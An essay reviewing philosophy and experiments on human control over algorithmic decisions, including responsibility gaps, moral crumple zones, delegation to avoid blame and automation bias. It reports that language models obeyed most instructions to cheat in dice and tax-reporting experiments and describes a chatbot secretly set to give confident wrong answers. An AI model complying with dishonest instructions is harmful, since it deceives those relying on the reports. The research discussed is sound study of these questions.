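The German company Fobizz, for example, called its product an "AI Grading Assistant", which suggests that the teacher still does the grading. When Mühlhoff and Marte Henningsen tested it for *Chatbots im Schulunterricht* (2024), its grades were often random, and essays did not score better after the testers had followed its suggestions. Mühlhoff's *Rebuttal zu unseren Studien über KI-Korrektur- und Feedbacktools für den Schulunterricht* (2026) reports that, in the most extreme cases he observed, two other tools, FelloFish and Edaira, gave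 identical texts marks 24 and 35 percentage points apart. A teacher who passes on such a mark cannot justify it, because the tool might have given the same essay a different mark an hour later. Engineers may well fix the inconsistency. The teacher could then say that the tool treats every pupil alike, but she still could not explain why a particular essay deserved its mark.

In 2025, ProPublica published a set of prompts used in contract terminations. Sahil Lavingia, an engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had a model review Department of Veterans Affairs contracts and mark as "munchable" any that did not directly support patient care. The prompts did not define "core medical/benefits", so the model had to decide what patient care includes, and it saw only the first 10,000 characters of each contract. In one case, it found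 none of the details it was looking for but still marked as munchable a contract for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely.

These prompts show that Lavingia delegated a great deal of judgement to a model that knew very little. Lavingia said he knew that others would vet his list before anyone made a final decision. ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of the listed contracts, but the prompts can't show how carefully anyone read those contracts first. Mühlhoff's method therefore needs other evidence, because abdication also depends on how people treat the model's answer.

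Mühlhoff's standard is also strict. Patients seldom control the basis of their doctor's knowledge, yet few people would call it abdication to take the prescribed pills. He could answer that a doctor can explain the prescription and take responsibility for it. The demand for independent judgement conflicts more sharply with Raz's view, which implies that an officer who is less accurate than the program should stop acting on her own judgement.

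### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven examine the whole arrangement of people, rules and machines, not one user's request. They start from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, under which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic may agree that he ought to go out to help someone in the street, yet stay indoors because his behaviour doesn't respond to the reasons he recognises. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process by which people act, and derive two conditions it must meet to be under meaningful human control.

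Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. The test, which draws on Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, is to ask what the system would have done if the facts had been different. One example in the paper is a program that distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves. Its answers were good, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Researchers had trained it badly on purpose to see whether people would notice. A fraud program that stops payments when a family earns too much has the same fault if it also stops them when an employer has entered a month's wages twice. One wrong file doesn't settle the matter, because under this account somebody must still decide how much reliability is enough.

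Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and appreciate their own moral responsibility for it. That person need not be at the controls when the harm happens. A drunk driver may be incapable of steering at the moment of the crash, but her responsibility traces to her decision to drink. A pilot ought to check before he flies that the cockpit will let him do his duty. If he could have checked and didn't, he cannot later claim that the system left him no choice. If he did check, but the designers had misunderstood their own product, the responsibility traces to them.

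Even a highly intelligent system that responds to every relevant reason can fail the tracing condition, according to a line from the original paper quoted in *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025). The condition would therefore rule out handing decisions to the wise machines that Bentham's Bulldog imagines, unless some human still understood and endorsed what they did.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can meet both conditions and still pursue bad goals. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) describes the reverse case, in which someone gets a good outcome without having control. A man signs up for a dating app's experiment without understanding the consent form, and the app gives him the poorest match its algorithm can find. The match turns out to be the first partner who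 has ever suited him. He had no control, because he would have refused the match if he had known how the app chose it.

*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) adapts the two conditions to scientists who use machine learning and treats control as a matter of degree. That seems right for offices too, since a manager who reviews one file in twenty has more control than one who reviews none.

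### Whose reasons count

The tracking condition leaves open whose reasons a system should respond to. Herman Veluwenkamp proposed counting only good reasons, not whatever motivates the user. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, replies with the example of a gambling addict who tells his self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he plans to gamble away his child's college fund. The decision is terrible, but it is doubtful that the car should refuse to drive him.

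Mecacci and Santoni de Sio rank reasons by how close they are to the action. In their example, Lucy takes the wheel of her automated car because she feels like driving. When she fails to slow down for an obstruction, the car takes back control, because her wish to drive now conflicts with a more distant reason, safety. Under their rule, the more distant reason wins whenever two conflict. That gives the right answer for Lucy, but the more distant reason is not always the more important one. If she had long planned to be home for a football match and passed an injured cyclist on the way, the nearer reason, helping the cyclist, should win.

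Kuilman (2025), in *AI that Glitters is not Gold*, doubts that designers can know all the relevant reasons in advance. For example, the designer of a fraud-detection program may not know about the payroll software that enters wages twice. Kuilman therefore wants people to be able to contest a system throughout its life, so that its owners can adapt it to reasons the designers missed.

Kozlovski's own objection is that reasons sometimes fail to settle a choice even when nobody has missed any. Someone choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist may find that neither is better, but that they aren't exactly equal either. A program that picks one cannot be following the balance of reasons, because the reasons favour neither. Kozlovski cites the philosopher Ruth Chang, who thinks people shape their own lives in such cases by committing to one option. If she is right, someone who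 lets a program pick his career loses a chance to shape his life, and the program's accuracy can't make up for that because neither option was the correct one. This supports the value claim for some personal choices. It matters much less for the family's file, because the wage slips settle whether the family earned too much.

AI agents raise a further difficulty because they may take dozens of small steps an hour. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine a research leader whose agent answers her letters and arranges her meetings. If she approves every reply, she gains little from the agent, and if she only looks at general patterns, she may discover a harm too late to prevent it. They suggest that before the agent starts, she set out rules, values and conditions for referring matters back to her, and that she revise them after inspecting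 what it did. A benefits office could similarly tell its program to refer every file in which the unexplained income equals exactly one month's wages. But somebody would have to think of that rule first, and an office with a long list of rules may believe it has more control than it does.

### The responsibility gap and its critics

Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that people are responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough, and that neither its maker nor its user can do this if it keeps learning while in use. In his view, society would have to give up such machines or accept harms for which nobody is responsible.

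In 2007, Robert Sparrow illustrated the problem with a hypothetical autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. It seems unfair to blame the programmers for what the weapon learned later, or the commander for a target the weapon chose itself. Punishing the weapon makes no sense if it cannot suffer. Sparrow thought nobody may wage war unless someone can be held responsible for the deaths, so he concluded using such weapons would be wrong.

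In a case Kozlovski discusses, Herbert, who makes the final decisions on hiring, rejects an applicant, April, because a program recommended rejecting her. The program is biased against Black women, but it is accredited, and Herbert justifiably believes it has no such bias. He didn't know he was discriminating, so it seems unfair to blame him. He also can't explain why the program marked April down, and the decision reveals nothing about his values. Kozlovski concludes that it is difficult to hold Herbert directly responsible in any of these senses.

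That leaves many people with something to explain. Herbert can say why he relied on the program, his company can say why it bought it, and whoever accredited it can say how they tested for bias. Frank Hindriks and Veluwenkamp deny on similar grounds that responsibility gaps exist. They argue that either the harm was a blameless accident or people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame. They think we should worry instead about a "control gap", which exists when a machine carries more risk than is morally acceptable. Daniel Tigard also denies that responsibility gaps exist, but because he thinks our ways of holding others responsible are flexible enough to include machines. It is hard to see, though, what a family would gain from holding a fraud program responsible.

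Hindriks and Veluwenkamp are convincing about the benefits office, where the employer, the programmers and the managers could each have caught the double entry. They are less convincing about disasters that happen because many people each make a small, excusable mistake, since nobody's share of the blame matches the harm. But large organisations produced such disasters long before they had computers. Loi and Spielkamp make this point about accountability in general, and doubt that the problem is unique to AI.

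Baum and colleagues try to fill the gap by arguing for strict answerability, under which whoever set a system to work owes an explanation for what it did, even if she was not at fault, because she had an earlier chance to take precautions. The family would at least have somebody to question, but they might still have nobody to blame, and many people who complain of a gap want somebody to blame.

A US court took a similarly direct approach after DOGE used ChatGPT to justify terminating grants. Its ruling, as quoted by Tech Policy Press, called ChatGPT's classifications "the Government's own for constitutional purposes", because DOGE had selected the tool and written the prompt. The ruling settles which institution is legally responsible, but not which official deserves the blame. Kuilman thinks facts about who knew or caused what cannot settle that either, because nobody knows in advance about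 failures they haven't imagined. We also need a norm about who ought to answer for such failures, and Kuilman favours placing more responsibility on those who profit from a technology's influence over its users.

### The moral crumple zone

People can also close a responsibility gap by blaming the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. Blaming the operator protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

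In 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Prosecutors declined to charge the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was at fault for streaming a television show on her phone, but Uber had recently cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one, and its software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. An operator who did something wrong can still be a moral crumple zone if she takes far more of the blame than her share of the control justifies.

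Loi and Spielkamp describe a personnel officer in a similar position. She is poorly trained and has little time, and her managers press her to use a program that ranks job applicants, including for posts it doesn't suit. She can honestly explain that following the ranking seemed the best she could do, but no reasonable applicant would be satisfied with that. Loi and Spielkamp say that punishing her for the unfair result would not achieve accountability either. A rejected applicant may have a right to an explanation from the officer's department but not from her boss, who set the deadlines.

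### Autonomy within a domain

Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, ask how a system affects the person making the decisions. They define domain-specific autonomy as the capacity for self-governed action within a particular field of skill. It requires competence in that field and values that are genuinely one's own, and people can lose it at work while keeping it everywhere else. They accept that a programmer who can no longer write code unaided, but writes better code with an assistant, may have lost nothing important. They worry more about people who lose control over their own values or the ability to make decisions.

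Their most useful point is that AI systems seldom give warning signs when they fail. A damaged shovel looks damaged, and a radiologist who sees a patient fail to hold their breath during an MRI scan knows that the image will be inaccurate. But a wrong answer from an AI system usually looks like a right one, so people can't tell when to stop trusting the system and start checking it. A user may therefore lack competence on her first day with the system, before her skills have faded and without anyone pressuring her.

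A person who hands decisions to a system may, over the years, lose skill and confidence, or drift towards different values without noticing. Buijsman and colleagues recommend measures such as warnings about likely failures and deliberate pauses for reflection. They admit that it is still hard to make a system report its own uncertainty reliably.

### Three benefits officers

Suppose three officers each see the score of 87 for the family whose employer entered a month's wages twice. The first has time to open the wage slips and permission to override the score. The second has ninety seconds per case, too little to open anything. The third has time and finds the duplicate, but her managers discipline anyone who overrides a score, so she stops the payments. All three offices could truthfully say that a human had reviewed the file.

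| Test | Unhurried officer | Rushed officer | Threatened officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use (Mühlhoff) | Passes if she opens the slips | Fails, as she cannot judge independently | Fails, as she cannot justify what she does |
| Tracking | Passes if the slips can change her decision | Fails, as the payments stop whatever the slips show | Fails, as the payments stop although she knows better |
| Tracing | Passes if she understands the score's limits | Depends on her managers | Depends mainly on her managers |
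| Domain-specific autonomy | Doubtful if nothing warns her which files to check | Fails for lack of competence | She is competent but cannot act on it |
| Moral crumple zone | Little risk | High risk | High risk |

Mühlhoff wrote about language models, but his conditions carry over easily to a fraud score.

The tests disagree about the unhurried officer if she presses stop without opening the slips. She fails Mühlhoff's test and probably tracking, since the family's real income made no difference to the result. The charge of abdication fits her better than it fits either of her colleagues, because she could have checked and chose not to. Buijsman and colleagues offer her a partial excuse. If nearly all the scores are right and the wrong ones look just like the others, even a conscientious officer may stop checking. The strength of this excuse depends on how long checking would take, and ten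 minutes is a short time to spend when a family has rent due on Friday.

The rushed officer has little information and little time. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* includes both among its reasons for not treating an operator's presence as control. The officer has not abdicated, because she never had a real chance to decide. It is harder to say whether her office has. Her managers want to clear files quickly, and the office responds very well to that reason. To conclude that the office fails the tracking condition, one has to judge that paying families what they are due matters more than saving staff time. It surely does, but that is a moral judgement that the tracking condition cannot supply.

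Tracing may give the opposite result for the same office. If the head of the office knowingly accepted the errors that a ninety-second limit causes, and answers for them, the office meets the tracing condition. It still lacks meaningful human control, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require both conditions. If nobody worked out what the time limit would do, tracing fails too, and the managers have abdicated. Tomašev and colleagues would also ask whether anyone can undo the result, since they want stricter safeguards for irreversible tasks. Ninety seconds may be enough for a decision that the office can correct the next day, but it may be too short for one that leads to an eviction, which a later payment will not undo.

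The threatened officer's judgement is intact. She is more blameworthy than the rushed officer for stopping the payments because she knows more about the family's file, but the threat reduces her blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recall an example in which a captain tells a man called Jim to choose one prisoner to be shot, or all of them will die. They cite Frances Kamm's analysis, on which the responsibility goes back to the captain. A reprimand is a much weaker threat than a massacre, so it excuses the officer less. She could still tell the mother about the duplicate and explain how to appeal.

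The threatened officer's managers have not necessarily abdicated either. If they understand the program, watch its results and could change the rule at any time, they are still making the decision, though badly. Explaining the score better would not help this family, because the officer already knows the score is wrong.

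## Experiments and surveys on why people hand decisions over

We cannot tell from a benefits officer's click why she deferred to the score, so economists and psychologists have designed experiments to separate the possible motives. Participants mostly play for small sums with strangers, which makes a motive easier to isolate but does not show how strong it would be in an office with a supervisor and a queue.

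### Delegating to avoid blame

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, put students in Zurich into groups of four. One student, the dictator, had 20 points to divide. He could give everyone five, or take nine, give nine to a second student and leave the other two with one each. In some sessions he could also pass the choice to the second student, who would gain equally from the unfair division. In some sessions, one of the other two could then spend a point to deduct up to seven points from the others.

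When nobody could punish, 17% of 35 dictators delegated the choice, compared with 56% of 36 when the losers could punish. Dictators who chose the unfair division themselves lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. When a delegate chose it, the dictator lost an average of 1.31 and the delegate lost 3.96. In a ten-round version, dictators delegated more as they gained experience, from 53% of decisions in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

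This is good evidence that people delegate to avoid blame. The dictators did so even though it meant giving up control of the result, and 12 of the 20 delegates in the main version divided the points fairly. The 17% who delegated without any threat of punishment are harder to explain, because delegating could only lower their earnings. Perhaps they wanted to be rid of the choice or to feel less guilty about it, but they were only six people out of 35.

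In another version, dictators could leave the choice to a die with a 40% chance of the unfair result. Although nobody thinks a die is responsible for anything, dictators lost fewer points when the die produced the unfair division (2.98) than when they chose it themselves (4.64). Hill (2015), in *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?*, found that people could also escape blame by delegating to someone with no power to change the outcome. A manager who wants to avoid blame can therefore delegate to an officer who has ninety seconds per file and doesn't really decide.

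Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, tested whether delegating to an algorithm protects people from punishment as much as delegating to a person does. They had 149 participants at a German university solve ten logic puzzles. Each participant then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would determine a stranger's payment. The agent was another participant for about half of them and, for the rest, an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The stranger could raise or lower the chooser's pay by up to €4, depending on who had given the answer and whether it was right.

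After a wrong answer, strangers gave an average of €1.30 to people who had relied on the algorithm and €0.85 to people who had relied on their own work (p = 0.041). With a human agent, the gap was only about €0.10 and could easily be due to chance. Relying on the algorithm therefore seems to have reduced the penalty for a wrong answer somewhat, while relying on a human seems not to have, although Feier and colleagues did not test whether the two gaps differed. Calling a smaller bonus "blame" is also rather strong.

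The participants took little advantage of this. In the algorithm group 56% delegated, compared with 46% in the human group, but with so few people a gap of that size would not be unusual by chance. In both groups, those who thought they had made more mistakes were more likely to delegate. They apparently did so because they wanted the stranger to get a correct answer, which Grove and Meehl would have considered the right reason.

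### Telling a machine to cheat

People may also want cover from their own conscience. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had 597 Americans report ten die rolls that only they could see. They earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and 95% of these were honest. The others had to instruct a program to report for them, in one of three ways:

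- They wrote down what it should report for each possible roll. About 75% told it to be honest.
- They picked a set of examples for it to learn from. About half picked the honest set.
- They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". About 15% chose full accuracy.

The researchers counted any other setting of the dial as at least partial cheating, so the last group includes people who moved it only one notch. Even so, the difference is very large for a task worth at most 60 cents. People who would not write "report a six when I roll a two" were willing to ask for profit and let the program work out how to get it.

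In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did so whichever method they had, although the researchers had predicted that more would delegate when they could give vague instructions, which make it easier to deny having asked for a lie. Those who delegated through the dial cheated as much as in the first experiment, so people took advantage of vague instructions when they had them but did not delegate in order to use them.

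In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for human agents and for language models. They were not clearly more likely to ask a machine than a person to cheat at dice. When the task was reporting earnings for tax, they asked machines to declare 82.9% of their income and humans 85.0%, a small but statistically reliable difference. The agents differed much more in how often they obeyed. According to Köbis and colleagues, human agents obeyed about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although they earned more by obeying, while the models obeyed about 95% in the dice game and 60% in the tax game. The models dated from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently, but the findings about what people ask for don't depend on how the models respond.

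Dishonest delegation is poor evidence that people wish to be directed. Like Wiener's gadget worshiper, someone who turns the dial to profit has decided what she wants and uses the program to get it. When Köbis and colleagues asked participants in the language experiments how they would like to do the task in future, 74% said they would rather do it themselves, including most of those who had cheated.

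Delegation can also make people behave better. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022) used a game in which a group must contribute enough money to avert a shared loss. People who delegated to programs were more cooperative. One possible reason is that people who instruct an agent in advance cannot back out in a moment of selfishness. If so, some people delegate to hold themselves to a decision rather than to give it up.

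### Paying to keep a decision

Many people will give up money to make a decision themselves, which suggests that people do not generally want relief from deciding. In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) let participants bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Participants had already estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Given those estimates, someone interested only in money would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of the decisions. Participants did so in 64.9% and gave up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings to keep control.

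People differed a good deal in how much they valued control. In a 2012 version of the paper, based on students in Delaware, Owens and colleagues reported that the most common premium was zero, more than a quarter of participants had a positive one, and some preferred to depend on their partner. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, found a more widespread attachment to control, with a large majority of participants valuing the right to decide beyond what it earned them.

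In a quiz, though, betting on yourself also expresses pride in your own ability. *Choosing (not) to choose* (Freundt, Herz and Kopp, 2026) removed ability from the experiment. Its 1,422 online participants first made ten choices between lotteries, which the researchers used to find two lotteries that each person considered equally good. Participants then said whether they would pay to choose between the two themselves, or pay to have another participant choose for them. Because they liked both lotteries equally, no one could make a better choice for them than they could themselves, or a worse one. The researchers repeated the experiment in a laboratory and ran an online version in which a coin toss replaced the other participant.

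| Who would choose instead | Paid to choose | Paid nothing either way | Paid to delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another participant, online (1,422 people) | 53.8% | 19.1% | 27.1% |
| Another student, in a laboratory (123 people) | 45.5% | 31.7% | 22.8% |
| A coin toss, online (195 people) | 46.7% | 22.1% | 31.3% |

This is close to the test that the motive claim needs, because the delegate is no more accurate than the participant. Most online participants would give up money to choose for themselves, on average 14% of the lottery's value. But more than a quarter would give up money *not* to choose, on average 9% of its value. Some of them probably answered carelessly, since the share falls to 22% among the people whose lottery choices were most consistent. The motive claim still seems to be true for a sizeable minority, since nobody in this experiment could blame the delegate for harming a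 third party.

These people wanted to avoid choosing between two equally good gambles, a choice that hardly mattered. Freundt and colleagues also point out that some people like to leave such choices to chance, and their experiment does not separate this preference from a dislike of choosing. A person who lets a stranger pick the lottery might still insist on choosing her own doctor. The experiment shows that some people dislike deciding in itself, but not that they would hand over a decision they cared about.

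On average, people would pay only about half as much to stop a coin toss from deciding for them as to stop another person from doing so. They seem to have disliked, in part, being subject to somebody else's will. If a fraud score feels more like a coin toss than like a colleague, an officer may give way to it more easily than she would to a person, even if she has no wish to be directed. But nobody has shown that scores do feel like that, and a score, unlike a coin toss, is supposed to be informative.

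### Why people reject some algorithms and follow others

Studies of whether people rely on algorithms appear to conflict. In 2015 the psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described "algorithm aversion". Their participants chose whether to bet on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, for example about how well students would do in a business programme. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to bet on it, even when they had also seen the human forecaster make larger ones.

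But in 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported "algorithm appreciation". In one experiment, about 200 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice and could then revise their guess. Those who believed the advice came from an algorithm moved about 45% of the way towards it, while those who believed the same advice came from other people moved about 30%.

Part of the explanation is that only some of these participants had seen the algorithm fail. Logg's participants got no feedback, so they judged the algorithm by its reputation. In the benefits office, an officer who has seen the program mishandle a duplicated month may come to distrust it too much, while a colleague who never opens the slips will see no reason to distrust it.

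The two studies also differed in how much control participants gave up. Logg's participants received advice but gave the final answer themselves, whereas Dietvorst's could not change the model's forecasts. When Dietvorst and his colleagues later let people adjust the forecasts, resistance fell sharply. In one experiment, about 70% chose to use the model when they could change its forecasts by up to two points on a 100-point scale, compared with fewer than half when they could change nothing. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites this work as evidence that people refuse to use even far better algorithms unless they can have some small effect on the result.

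This suggests that people accept delegation more readily than abdication, which counts against the motive claim. The result is less reassuring about the control claim, because two points in a hundred is hardly any control, yet it satisfied most people. An office could probably get its staff to accept a fraud program happily by giving them an override button that changes almost nothing.

People also rely more on algorithms when a task is harder. In a 2021 study by Eric Bogert, Aaron Schecter and Richard Watson, people estimating the size of crowds in photographs relied more on an algorithm's advice, compared with advice from other people, as the crowds grew larger. That is sensible if algorithms count large crowds better than people do. Difficulty would also explain deference to a fraud score without appealing to shame or laziness, because an officer who cannot see how to judge a complicated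 file has a reason to follow a tool that is presented as able to judge it.

Moral stakes, by contrast, make people less willing to delegate to a machine. Feier and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Gogoll and Uhl, in which people strongly avoided giving an algorithm a task that affected somebody else's earnings. Lack of trust didn't seem to explain this, and the researchers could not identify the cause. People might expect others to condemn them for leaving such a task to a machine. If so, they may be mistaken, since the strangers in the puzzle experiment were slightly more generous to people whose algorithm had failed. People who discovered this might start delegating to avoid blame, as the Zurich dictators did over ten rounds.

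An officer faces several of these influences at once. Her decision affects the family's rent, which makes it a moral one and should make her reluctant to leave it to a program. But the file is complicated, she rarely learns which scores were wrong, and her supervisor will blame her for overruling a score but not for following it. So she may well follow the score, even while telling a pollster that a person ought to decide.

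### What people say they want

In 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, Pew Research Center and Elon University asked experts whether, by 2035, AI systems would let people easily control most technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. Of the 540 who answered, 56% said no and 44% said yes. The organisers invited people they considered knowledgeable, so the results can't be generalised to all experts.

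Respondents were asked what would happen, not what should, and the written answers in Pew Research Center's *Expert essays on human agency and digital life* (2023) show that the same vote could have many different reasons. The forecaster Paul Saffo expected the owners of AI systems to leave users "just enough agency to keep you from noticing your captivity". Maggie Jackson, a writer, blamed people's "innate weakness", which is closer to the claim about motive. The futurist Jamais Cascio thought that people would most often believe they were in control while choosing from options a system had narrowed for them. He thought people would less often know they were not in control and like it that way, and he supposed that even then they would have seen the machines do better.

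Some respondents also said what they wanted. The computer scientist Raymond Perrault thought human control mattered more when a system was more likely to be wrong and when its mistakes would have worse consequences. Marcus Foth said it would be "absolutely a good thing" if the humans now in control no longer were, given the state of the planet. He objected to the people in charge, so his answer doesn't show whether he would like someone else to make his decisions for him.

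The public draws similar distinctions. In June 2025, Pew asked 5,023 American adults whether AI should play a big role, a small role or no role in various activities. About 70% said it should play at least a small role in looking for fraud in government benefits claims, and 74% said the same of forecasting the weather. But 73% wanted it to play no role in advising people about their faith in God, and around two-thirds wanted it to have none in judging whether two people could fall in love. About six in ten wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives.

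These answers don't suggest that the population longs for direction. But a "small role" in finding fraud could mean adding up wage slips or stopping a family's payments, and respondents had no way to say which they accepted. The reasons for answering "no role" are also unclear. A person may answer that way about religious advice because she thinks each believer must settle questions of faith alone, or because she thinks today's chatbots give bad advice, in which case she would change her mind if they improved.

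What people say may also have little to do with what they do. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for a report published in 2025. Among employees who used AI at work, about two-thirds admitted to relying on its output without evaluating it. People can sincerely want control and still skip the checking when they are busy, so researchers need records of what people ask chatbots as well as surveys.

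Even careful questionnaires may fail to measure how much people value making their own decisions. Freundt and colleagues gave several hundred of their participants standard psychological scales for autonomy, self-efficacy and desire for control. The scores were almost unrelated to how much people would pay to choose. Most of those scales measure how much control people think they have rather than how much they want, but the scale for desire for control did no better. A poll in which most people call control important is therefore weak evidence that they would give anything up to keep it.

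### Does anyone want to be made?

The motive claim is true of some people and some decisions. The dictator-game players in Zurich wanted to avoid blame, the puzzle-solvers who doubted their own answers wanted accuracy, and about a quarter of the people choosing lotteries wanted to avoid choosing. Only this last group comes close to a "will to be made", and only in the sense of wanting their decisions made for them. None of these people needed to want someone else to set their purposes, and they kept the right to choose who would decide.

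These studies offer no support for the other sense, the wish to be a designed product. If people felt Promethean shame, we would expect them to prefer a machine to a person even when the machine is no better. Feier and colleagues made almost exactly that comparison, and the ten-point difference they found may be due to chance. If a larger experiment confirmed the difference, expected blame would still explain it more simply than shame. In Gogoll and Uhl's experiment, people tended to avoid the machine.

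Participants in these experiments were not asked whether they felt inferior to machines, so the results cannot rule out that a few do and defer for that reason. A researcher could test this by measuring that feeling first, then offering people a program that is no more accurate than they are, saves no effort and gives no protection from blame. If those who felt most inferior handed over more decisions than the rest, that would be evidence for Anders's claim, which his example of the exhibition visitor could not provide.

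## Experiments on whether people catch a system's errors

Someone who wants to keep control of a decision may still fail to notice when the system advising her is wrong. Psychologists can test part of the control claim by giving people advice that the experimenters know is wrong and counting how often they reject it. Participants have full authority to overrule the system and usually plenty of time, so if they follow bad advice, it isn't because a supervisor made them.

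### Automation bias in the cockpit

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's prompts instead of looking and checking for oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the standard definition, by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, which covers two kinds of error. People make a commission error when they act on a wrong prompt, as when a benefits officer stops a family's payments because of a mistaken fraud score. They make an omission error when they miss a problem because the system failed to flag it, as when the officer approves a fraudulent claim because the program gave it a low score.

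*Automation*, Skitka's 1990s report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights. They kept a target centred with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. This group knew that the gauges were always right but the aid could be wrong. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

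Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges and map contradicted them. Yet they did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the unaided students.

The students estimated that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when it was actually right 94% of the time. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. But they reported this after the flights, so some may have been excusing their lapses.

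Experience did not keep professional pilots from making errors in a related simulation. According to Aviation Today (2000), almost all shut down an engine after a false fire message, although they could have checked five other signs of fire. Afterwards, they said such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire.

### Wrong advice from chatbots

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a confident explanation.

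People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer wrongly. They consulted it on about half the puzzles and followed four in five of the wrong answers it gave them. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those working alone. People who had faced more wrong answers were not reliably less confident.

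Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender" and describe it as an abdication of critical evaluation, but their figures support a milder description. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach on their own, so many of those who followed it would have been wrong anyway. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. Since the chatbot was right about half the time, its users still got about 51% right on average, slightly more than people working alone. They also rejected 20% of its wrong answers but only 7% of its right ones, so some of them must have been checking.

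In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and deliberately chose a language model whose advice was almost always wrong. In one experiment, people without the model said "I don't know" 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people who could consult it. In another, access to the model cut the share of right answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100. The model reduced "I don't know" answers by about as much when its advice appeared unasked.

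These participants could not look up the answer. Someone who never noticed the uniform has no evidence against the chatbot, so if she believes chatbots are right three times in four, even a confidence of 76 is reasonable. Her mistake is overestimating how often chatbots are right, and to correct it she would have to learn how often they are wrong.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to distrust a chatbot that has been wrong. Participants answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot that argued for one answer. Some had a chatbot with a record of being right, and others had one with a record of being wrong. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to accept the accurate chatbot's advice 67% of the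 time and the inaccurate one's 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the inaccurate chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%, which Jones and colleagues treat as no real difference.

A benefits officer rarely learns which scores were wrong, so she usually works without such feedback.

### Doctors and planted errors

Experts have more knowledge to help them catch a mistake. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced readers, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

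General training in AI does not seem to be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half of them could consult ChatGPT's ordinary recommendations on six invented patients, and they scored 84.9% on average. The other half, whose recommendations contained deliberate errors for three of the patients, scored 73.3%. About 70% of the doctors in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Every doctor had access to it, so the trial cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

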